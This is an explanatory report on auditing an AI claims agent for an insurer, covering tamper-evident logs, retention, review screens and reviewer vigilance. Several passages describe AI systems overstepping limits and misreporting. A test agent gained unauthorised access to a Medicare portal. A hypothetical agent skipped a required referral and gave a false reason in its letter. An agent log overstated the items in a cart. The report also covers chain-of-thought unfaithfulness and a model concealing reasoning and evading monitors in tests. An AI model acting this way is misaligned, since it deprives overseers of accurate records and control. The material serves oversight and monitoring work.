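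The insurer also has to decide what happens when the recorder fails. Payments should stop, since a customer can usually wait an hour and an unrecorded payment may be impossible to explain later. Harmless lookups could continue if the software logs when the gap in the record starts and ends.

A system independent of the agent also needs to record approvals. In an invented example from Zhao, an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. A reviewer can tell from the log that the chat window registered a confirmation under someone's account, but not whether that person authorised the specific recipient and attachment, as the firm's policy required.

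### Linking entries with a hash chain

The hashes that confirm a stored document is unaltered can do the same for log entries. SHA-256, a common method, turns an entry of any length into a hash of 64 characters. Changing one digit of the entry produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different entries with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the text of the entry together with the fingerprint of the entry before. Here are three entries from the kitchen-floor claim, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters:

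| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy version 7 covers labour | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Order to pay $3,400: blocked | 7c1e | b38a |
| 3 | Order to pay $1,900: allowed | b38a | 49d2 |

Suppose somebody later changes the amount in entry 2 to $1,900. When an auditor recalculates the fingerprints from the top, entry 1 still gives 7c1e, but entry 2 now gives e05f, which does not match the b38a stored in entry 3 as entry 2's fingerprint. Correcting the fingerprint stored in entry 3 would change entry 3's own fingerprint and break the link to entry 4. Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain, because entry 3 would refer to a fingerprint that no remaining entry has.

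The chain shows that somebody changed the log and roughly where, but the insurer needs a backup to restore the original text.

### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

To check an entry in a hash chain, an auditor needs every entry between it and a fingerprint the auditor already trusts. At 20 entries per claim, the insurer's agent produces 200,000 entries a day, nearly all about other customers. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check one entry without reading the rest.

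In a tree with four entries, A, B, C and D, the software calculates a fingerprint for each entry. It then combines the fingerprints of A and B, does the same for C and D, and combines the two results into a single fingerprint called the root. To prove that B belongs to the tree, the insurer gives the auditor entry B, the fingerprint of A, and the combined fingerprint of C and D. The auditor calculates B's fingerprint, combines it with A's, and combines the result with that of C and D. The auditor then compares the final fingerprint with the root, which would not match if B had changed.

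Doubling the number of entries adds only one fingerprint to the proof. For 200,000 entries, the proof contains 18 fingerprints, or less than 600 bytes. The customer's lawyer could therefore confirm, without seeing entries about anyone else's claim, that the insurer had not altered an entry about the customer's.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, already works this way. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the method to agents, also describes a consistency proof, which shows that a later version of a log contains the earlier version unchanged. If Tuesday's log passes this test against Monday's, the insurer has only added entries. The proofs stay small even for very large logs. The paper cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

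### Why an outsider must hold the latest fingerprint

An operator that controls the whole log could replace it with a different one whose fingerprints all agree. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore observes that if the operator runs the log, outsiders still have to trust the operator, even when nobody is supposed to edit it. Someone other than the operator has to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint.

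The insurer could send the root to its audit firm every hour, or to a timestamping service that signs the root together with the time. Three months later, an auditor would recalculate the root from the insurer's log and compare it with the outside copy. If they match, nobody has altered the entries since the insurer sent the root. A year of hourly roots takes up about 280 kilobytes.

Entries written since the last root lack this protection, so a shorter interval between roots leaves less of the log exposed. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registering important records with an outside log before they leave the operator's systems, or as soon as the network allows. The outside log returns a receipt, after which the operator can't deny that the record existed in that form. The outside log also prevents the operator from showing two auditors different histories. Operators that don't want to rely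 on one outside log can register their records with several and check that they agree.

### What a valid fingerprint leaves open

A fingerprint does not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a programming agent's record and then made the scaffolding write false records in 28 runs. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records afterwards.

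Signatures and externally held fingerprints do not show that the log is complete. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories that leave the same records. Suppose that in one version of March the insurer's agent made 200 payments above $5,000, all with approval. In the other, it also made one unapproved payment above $5,000 that never reached the log. The entries, signatures and fingerprints are identical in both versions. An auditor who sees only these must therefore give the same verdict in both on whether every payment above $5,000 was approved. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version, so the verdict has to be "undecidable", however strong the cryptography is.

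*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for agents. Completeness is explicitly not a goal, since the recorder protects only the events that reach it.

### Sequence numbers and matching

The easiest way to test completeness is to have the gateway number its entries in order. If the log jumps from 5,117 to 5,119, an entry is missing. The insurer should send the latest number to the outside party along with the root, because otherwise nobody could tell if the last few entries had disappeared. A crash can also skip a number, so staff need to log an explanation for every gap.

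Numbering cannot reveal an action that never reached the gateway. For claims, the mail server should assign the number when the customer's message arrives, so that a claim the agent never opened would have a number but no outcome.

Matching the log against the records of the services the agent used is a stronger test. Each day, the insurer can compare the agent's logged payment orders with the bank's list of payments. A payment with no order in the log may have bypassed the gateway. An order with no payment may have failed, and the customer may still be waiting for her money. Software can do the comparison, so people only need to investigate the mismatches.

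Zhao illustrates the method with an agent that sends emails with attachments. For one email, the permission server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent's log recorded the email as sent at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway recorded it as delivered at 10:02:15. All three records had the same recipient and attachment hash. Comparing these details matters because two logs could contain the same number of emails but differ on what the agent sent.

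Elsewhere in the example, the agent's log has a valid signature and records three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The auditor cannot conclude that the agent sent the fourth, because a person could also have used that account. Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sent each message. Giving the agent an account that nobody else uses, as the insurer does, would also help.

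Matching works only for actions that leave a trace elsewhere. Reviewers can confirm which policies the agent looked up from the policy database's own access log, but the best available check on the agent's reasoning text is the copy the recorder made as the text left the model.

### Reconstruction drills

A complete log is of little use if nobody can find the relevant part. Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue investigates incidents in which employees used AI tools without permission. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, she recalls asking organisations for logs and hearing three days later that they could not find them or had never stored them. Some had not been logging events they believed they were logging.

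A drill can expose such gaps before a customer complains. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine suggests picking one consequential action that an agent took in the previous week, then using only existing records to explain why the system permitted it and what influenced the agent.

The insurer could make the exercise more demanding in three ways:

- Someone outside the team picks the case at random from the mail server's list of claims, which includes any that the agent's log missed.
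- Some cases are months old, so that the drill also tests whether the records last as long as they should.
- The team has four hours and may not ask the agent or its engineers what happened. A second person then checks the answer against the bank's records and the customer's letter.

The team should report every question it could not answer and the record that would have answered it. It may need a better way to search its logs if it ran out of time, and it needs to change what the software records if it found no policy text.

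One successful drill is weak evidence. If the insurer could not reconstruct 5% of its claims, a single random drill would miss the problem 95% of the time. A year of weekly drills would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one such claim.

The people who judge the evidence need practice too. Zhao proposes giving auditors cases with known violations and incomplete evidence, and scoring how often they correctly answer "undecidable", but has not yet run this test.

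### The Medicare portal and the delay before discovery

Drills and matching both depend on records that still exist. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

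Most of the dates below come from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, while the government documents show only that its security team had noted the incident by 12 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
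| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 11 or 12 August | OpenAI knows of the access | 54 or 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness in the portal | 89 |

A log that kept entries for 30 days would have deleted this one on 18 July, more than three weeks before OpenAI discovered the access. With 60 days, OpenAI would still have had its record, but Services Australia's entry would have been deleted before the agency heard anything. With 90 days, the agency would have had a day or two after confirming the weakness before its entry was deleted.

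OpenAI found the access by reviewing old test and training runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the delay could have been much longer. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI was reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Such a review requires keeping logs for at least 11 months.

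Monitoring can shorten the delay. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this let it alert New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But an alarm responds only to behaviour its designers anticipated, so the company still needs old logs for everything else.

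### Setting a retention period

To decide how long to keep its logs, the insurer can measure how long after each payment its customers complained. If 95% of complaints arrive within 14 months, one year is too short a time to keep logs. These figures can be misleading if the insurer already deletes records early, because it may have rejected late complaints or never investigated them. The insurer should also allow for the time customers have to sue.

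Records can be matched only while both sets exist, so the shorter retention period sets the limit. If the insurer keeps its payment log for six years but the policy database overwrites its access log after 30 days, entries older than 30 days can no longer be compared. The insurer should match the two logs daily and keep the results with the entries that support them. Once somebody reports a problem, staff also need a quick way to suspend deletion for the affected claims. Wityak warns that logs start to roll over as soon as an incident occurs, and that firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to be lost first.

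Keeping transcripts longer puts more people's privacy at risk. At 10,000 claims a day, the insurer's agent would accumulate about 3.7 million transcripts in one year and 22 million in six. A thief who broke in would therefore get six times as much data under six-year retention as under one-year retention, much of it about people who had never complained and might no longer be customers. According to Cyprus Mail, the Australian health insurer Medibank reported in 2022 that a breach had compromised personal data and health claims of about 9.7 million current and former customers.

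Kühlewind and Birkholz want operators to be able to register only a conversation's hash, or fingerprint, with an outside log. If the insurer's chain likewise contains hashes of photographs and letters rather than the files themselves, staff can delete a photograph without breaking the chain. The software should add random characters to a short entry, such as an amount, before calculating its hash. Otherwise, an outsider could guess the contents by trying every likely amount. Each registration still reveals that something happened at a particular time, so sending one root an hour for all claims reveals less than registering each claim separately.

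Deleting the text still removes evidence, such as whether an invoice included labour. The insurer could therefore keep full transcripts and documents in encrypted form until the customer's time to complain or sue has run out. It would let reviewers open only the case in dispute and would log each access. Once that period ends, it could delete the photographs, letters and reasoning text, and keep only amounts, dates, rule versions and hashes for as long as it needs to study payment patterns. The log should record the date of each deletion and the rule that required it, so that an auditor can distinguish a scheduled deletion from a missing record.

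## Presenting the record so that a person can follow it

A complete, protected record is usable only if a reviewer can find the entries that matter and check them in the time available. The kitchen-floor record has 14 rows, so a reviewer could read all of it. An agent that spends an afternoon browsing websites may leave a record of hundreds of actions and screenshots. Somebody then has to decide what the reviewer sees first, which affects the errors they catch.

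### Errors that people missed in a list of steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. Magentic-UI shows screenshots of the pages it visited next to its plan, descriptions of every action, and summaries of groups of actions.

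In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, but the final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

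In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The aquarium has separate prices for Washington state residents, but only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state. In the failed pizza attempt, the log listed three items as added to the cart when the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log.

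Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the steps only if something seemed wrong. This saves time, but it can't catch an estimated price that looks plausible. A reviewer who worked this way would probably pass the $1,900 payment too, since the amount doesn't look odd.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three summaries by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short text explaining the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a check mark next to each one the agent had completed, followed by the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium, one assumption might be that the family lives outside Washington.

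Each participant judged three finished tasks with each display, two of which had wrong answers. The full list of steps remained available.

| Display | Correct judgments on wrong answers | Correct judgments on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification, but each display came with different tasks, so its tasks may have been easier. The reasons participants gave are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a sensible sequence of steps can hide an error inside one of them. In the kitchen floor example, a flowchart reading "read claim, check policy, pay customer" would look reasonable.

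Some participants could not connect the specification's requirements to what the agent had done, and they went back to the full list of steps more often than with the other displays. But one participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two displays made the agent seem confident without any basis.

### The combined interface

The final interface linked the specification to the full list of steps. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant the agent had contradicted it. Selecting a requirement showed the supporting text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with a version of the original display. They had about five minutes for each task, and half the answers they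 judged were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. The result is then reduced slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For example, when participants missed an error, they rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 on average with the original display and 4.82 with the new one. Dividing the difference of 1.18 points by the standard deviation of about 1.34 gives 0.88, and multiplying that by a correction of 0.96 gives a g of 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

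| Measure | Original display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | -0.65 | -1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy on all tasks | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | -0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Judging from the published averages, participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because participants rejected no right answers with it, compared with two with the original. Participants who missed an error were also more confident with the new display that nothing was wrong.

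A sample of 12 leaves much of this uncertain. The confidence interval for accuracy, meaning the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study does not show that the interface makes no difference. The interval for time includes zero, so the gain in speed could be chance. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero and is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats 22 judgments as independent when some came from the same person. A study would need hundreds of participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as 0.18.

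Twelve people are enough to find out how reviewers go wrong, because a problem that affects a quarter of reviewers has a 97% chance of affecting at least one person in a random group of 12. The findings that reviewers missed assumptions and trusted a process that looked reasonable are therefore a better basis for design than the effect sizes. Participants in the last study could also do the task themselves in the browser, and this may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday work, especially when little was at stake.

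### When explanations help people reject wrong answers

An explanation shown beside an answer can help a reviewer find an error, but it can also persuade the reviewer to accept one. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people AI-generated answers about three science articles and made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could read the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an explanation that a language model wrote when asked to justify the answer.

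| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated from the two rows above) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The groups' overall accuracy differed too little to rule out chance. But the people given AI explanations accepted almost every right answer and most of the wrong ones, and the researchers found them significantly worse at spotting wrong answers than either of the other groups. An insurer that measured only overall accuracy could adopt the fastest display without noticing that its reviewers were missing most errors.

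When an answer combined information from several parts of the article, people given the full text did best, although their lead over the group given paragraphs could be due to chance. Insurance policies often grant cover in one clause and restrict it in another, so a reviewer who sees only the best-matching clause may miss the restriction.

Checking is much harder when the reader lacks the relevant knowledge. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high school graduates answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

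| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning text | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text makes people more likely to accept answers, whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, but the full reasoning text raised acceptance only of correct answers. Showing arguments for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, from 54% to 47%. But each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so even this drop could be due to chance.

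Participants were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. When they rated the reasoning text as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Asking the insurer's reviewers which display they prefer would therefore be a poor way to choose one.

Explanations can work very well when they make a mistake obvious. In one experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the kind of explanation that made mistakes most obvious cut the average rate at which people accepted the AI's wrong answers to 0%, though the researchers caution that this might not hold with more participants. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and so rely on the AI when checking is tiresome. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans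 Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's finding that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer.

Much of the difference between these experiments comes from how easy the answers were to check. The matching paragraphs let people compare an answer with its source in about half a minute. Readers could accept the verdict in the AI explanation without looking at the source, and the exam problems had no easy check at all. At the insurer, a reviewer would find nothing specific to check in "the payment reflects the terms of the policy", but would see the error in "Labour is excluded" within seconds if it were displayed beside the clause that covers labour.

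### Testing whether a chain of thought is faithful

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways it can be unfaithful, each of which needs a different test.

A model may reach an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. A hint that changes the model's answer should appear in a faithful chain of thought.

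Writing out the reasoning may also give the model extra computation it needs, even though the words do not describe that computation. Researchers test for this by deleting or altering parts of the reasoning. If the model performs just as well afterwards, its answer probably did not depend on what those parts said.

Finally, a model may hide information in its exact choice or order of words. Researchers test for this by rewording the model's reasoning without changing its apparent meaning and checking whether the model does worse. If it does, the original wording contained information that a human reader could not see.

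*Lie to Me* (2026) reports hint tests on 12 reasoning models. The models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. These rates are approximate because they come from a search for keywords such as "professor". A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. The gap is still large enough to justify keeping the reasoning as well as the answer. In the kitchen-floor case, the letter to the customer gave a labour exclusion as the reason, and only the reasoning text mentioned the payment limit.

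Readers can also misunderstand a faithful chain of thought. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) asked people which step in a reasoning text had influenced a later one, and checked their answers against influence measured by changing the text. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where most participants agreed, the majority was right only 42% of the time. A reviewer who wants to know whether a line in an invoice affected a payment would learn more by re-running the claim without that line.

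Models can also do a growing amount of work without writing any reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) tested models without a chain of thought on more than 30,000 questions. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person just over three minutes, and the length of task that models can complete at that success rate has doubled roughly every year for six years. Leaving $1,500 of labour out of an invoice takes a person seconds, so an agent could easily do it without writing down why.

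### OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually a second AI model, can use the record of a model's run to work out what the model did and why.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests, in which researchers give the monitor the chain of thought, the actions and final output, or all of these, and ask it a question whose answer they know. The question might be whether a hint changed Astra's answer, which steps Astra took to solve a problem, or whether Astra cheated on a programming task. The score depends on how many cases of the behavior the monitor detects and how many cases without the behavior it correctly rules out.

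Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol across most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but not in every test. On one set of health questions, information that the researchers added shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that appeared independent of that information. Astra's final answers to these questions cited the added information more often than its predecessor's did.

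Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought far better than earlier models. OpenAI gave the models instructions to follow while they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI told Astra not to reason about a history question, and Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk but still answered correctly.

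This ability is not evidence that Astra hides its reasoning when nobody asks it to, and most of OpenAI's worrying results came from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning inside ordinary text when a task requires written reasoning, but many steps in an insurance claim are too simple to require it.

Other developers may follow the same course. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, according to Davies and Bearman. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Google DeepMind says that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, but that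 the model's chain of thought remains legible.

### Why the reasoning is still worth keeping

In OpenAI's ordinary tests, monitors that could read Astra's chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that could see only its actions. OpenAI has also said that its chain-of-thought monitoring, if it had been running, would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. That is the company's own judgment of what might have happened, but it is consistent with the test results.

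When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a system and hide the sabotage, monitors that had access to its actions did much better than those that had only its chain of thought. Astra almost never evaded a specialised monitor that had both. The insurer's reviewers should therefore compare the chain of thought with the tool calls.

A reviewer should give more weight to a sign of a problem in a chain of thought than to the absence of one. If an agent writes "Materials alone are $1,900, which is under the limit", the reviewer has good reason to look for a blocked payment and can confirm it in the log of tool calls. If the agent had written only "payment approved", or nothing, the limit could still have affected its decision.

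The insurer may not be able to get the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May, OpenAI gave outside customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic offered either the full text or a summary but left the reasoning out by default for some models. The insurer should agree with the vendor on what it will receive before it buys a model. If it receives only a summary, the record should label it as a summary. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees no mention of the payment limit might conclude that the agent never considered it.

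### A screen for reviewing the disputed claim

The reviewer's screen for the kitchen-floor claim could open with the requirements that a correct settlement has to meet:

| Requirement | Finding | Linked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers this kind of damage | Met | The water damage clause in policy version 7 |
| The payment includes every item that the policy covers | Contradicted: $1,500 of labour unpaid | The invoice, the policy clause and the bank's confirmation |
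| The agent refers blocked payments to a claims handler | Contradicted: no referral in the log | System prompt version 31 and the blocked order for $3,400 |
| The letter gives the right reason for the amount | Contradicted: the letter says that the policy excludes labour | The letter and the policy clause |
| A burst pipe caused the damage | Unknown: no assessor's report | The customer's email and photographs |

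Below these, the screen would list the agent's assumptions, for example that the plumber's prices were fair. With this layout, the reviewer sees three contradictions before reading any of the steps, whereas the flowchart might have made this payment look proper.

Each link should open the original document at the relevant line, with the rest of the document available to read. The reviewer can then check the finding about labour against the policy clause in seconds and look for exceptions elsewhere in the policy. If the link opened the agent's description of the clause instead, the reviewer would see only the agent's claim again, much as the pizza log repeated a false count of the items in the cart. The full list of steps should be one click away, since participants in all three studies used it to understand how the agent had reached its result.

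The screen also needs to show what the agent looked for and did not find. Suppose on another claim it searched for the price of a discontinued floor tile, found none and used the average price of similar tiles. The screen should show the search, the empty result and the substitute price next to the amount paid. Otherwise the reviewer would see only a plausible price and could miss that it was an estimate, as happened in three of the six aquarium attempts with an estimated youth price. "Searched and found nothing" should also look different from "did not search", because information the agent never searched for may be easy to find.

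Whoever fills in the findings can mislead the reviewer. In the Microsoft Research studies, a requirement received a green check mark if the agent had recorded it as met, even when this was false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these check marks contributed to the false confidence. The insurer could use ordinary software to compare the amounts and look for a referral in the log, and leave questions of judgment, such as whether the plumber's price was fair, to the reviewer. For those questions, the screen could show the best argument that the payment was too low beside the best argument that it was too high, though the evidence for this format is still limited.

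Before adopting the screen, the insurer should test it on old claims whose errors it already knows, with some reviewers using the new screen and others the old one. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* proposes measuring whether people understand what each step contributes, whether they can find a faulty step, and whether their trust matches the evidence they see. The insurer should count errors caught and correct payments approved separately, and record how sure reviewers were each time they missed an error.

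## How reliably people catch errors when they review

A reviewer with a complete record and a clear display can still approve a wrong payment. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the Second World War, in radar operators, baggage screeners, radiologists and pilots. They have found four causes that matter for AI: attention declines during long sessions, people overlook what they rarely see, they follow a machine's wrong advice, and they lose skills they no longer practise. Research on people who supervise AI agents is newer, but several studies from 2026 have measured the same problem.

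### Attention during a long watch

British radar operators on wartime patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched, although they were well trained and highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a test that imitated the radar display. A pointer moved round a blank dial in regular steps, and the watcher had to notice occasional double jumps. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives the rate as about 12 double jumps per half-hour, or 12 in roughly 1,800 steps if the pointer moved once a second.

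A watch usually lasted two hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in *Workload Transition*, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes and more gradually after that. Many later experiments have reproduced this pattern, which Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) also describe in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In a typical experiment, at least half of the decline happens within 15 minutes.

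Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on the watchers' performance could reduce or eliminate the decline (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Urging people to pay closer attention had no effect. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

A claims reviewer's task is easier in one respect, because a claim stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, while the double jump in Mackworth's test lasted only a moment. The insurer should therefore measure whether its reviewers catch fewer errors at the end of an afternoon than at the start, rather than assume that they tire at the same rate as Mackworth's subjects.

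Psychologists still disagree about what changes during a watch. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may demand stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. It measures sensitivity with a quantity called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of real signals reported) − z(share of non-signals reported)

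Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a reviewer starts the day by flagging 80% of wrong payments and 10% of correct ones. The two z values are 0.84 and −1.28, so d′ is about 2.1. Two hours later the reviewer flags only 60% of wrong payments, and the false alarms show which change has taken place:

| Reviewer's state | Wrong payments flagged | Correct payments flagged | d′ |
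|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Later, if more reluctant to object | 60% | 3% | 2.1 |
| Later, if less able to see errors | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |

Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to the early 1960s, when one pair of researchers found growing reluctance to report and another found falling sensitivity. They add that a watcher who daydreams for a few minutes reports nothing, which can look like a mixture of both. Some recent studies cited by Hemmerich and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to reluctance and lapses of attention. The insurer should therefore record how many correct payments its reviewers flag, as well as how many errors they catch. Reviewers who have become reluctant may need reminding that errors still occur, while those who can no longer see them probably need a rest or a better display.

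### Overlooking rare errors

The insurer's reviewers would also have to find a few wrong payments among many correct ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found anything also stopped searching sooner.

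Radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare among the cases they read. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

People seem to miss these targets largely because they are reluctant to report them. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked for an oversized disk in a row of six. The researchers varied how often one appeared, from 2% to 36% of the time. As oversized disks became more common, people reported more of them and also raised more false alarms.

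Haste accounts for some of the misses too. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses that occur when targets are rare disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that corrections helped less when the images were as cluttered as real luggage. An insurer could cheaply hold each approved payment for a few minutes so that a reviewer who reconsiders can withdraw the approval.

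An improvement in the agent can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose reviewers missed wrong payments on claims at the same rates as people missed targets in those luggage images. If 100 of 1,000 payments were wrong, reviewers would catch 84 and miss 16, or 16%. If a better agent got only 10 wrong, they would catch seven and miss three, or 30%. Customers would still be better off with the better agent, but reviewers would catch far fewer errors for the same amount of reading.

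### Following wrong advice

The insurer's reviewer sees the agent's answer, but the volunteers and radiologists in these experiments had no suggested answer to look at. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested how such an answer affects experts. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them a rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen these ratings themselves, making the first ten correct and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

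| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong after bad advice. Some of these mistakes might not have changed a patient's treatment, since the scale has several neighbouring categories. The advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. If people miss bad advice more often when it is rare, as they do with target items in luggage searches, radiologists might be even less likely to question a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

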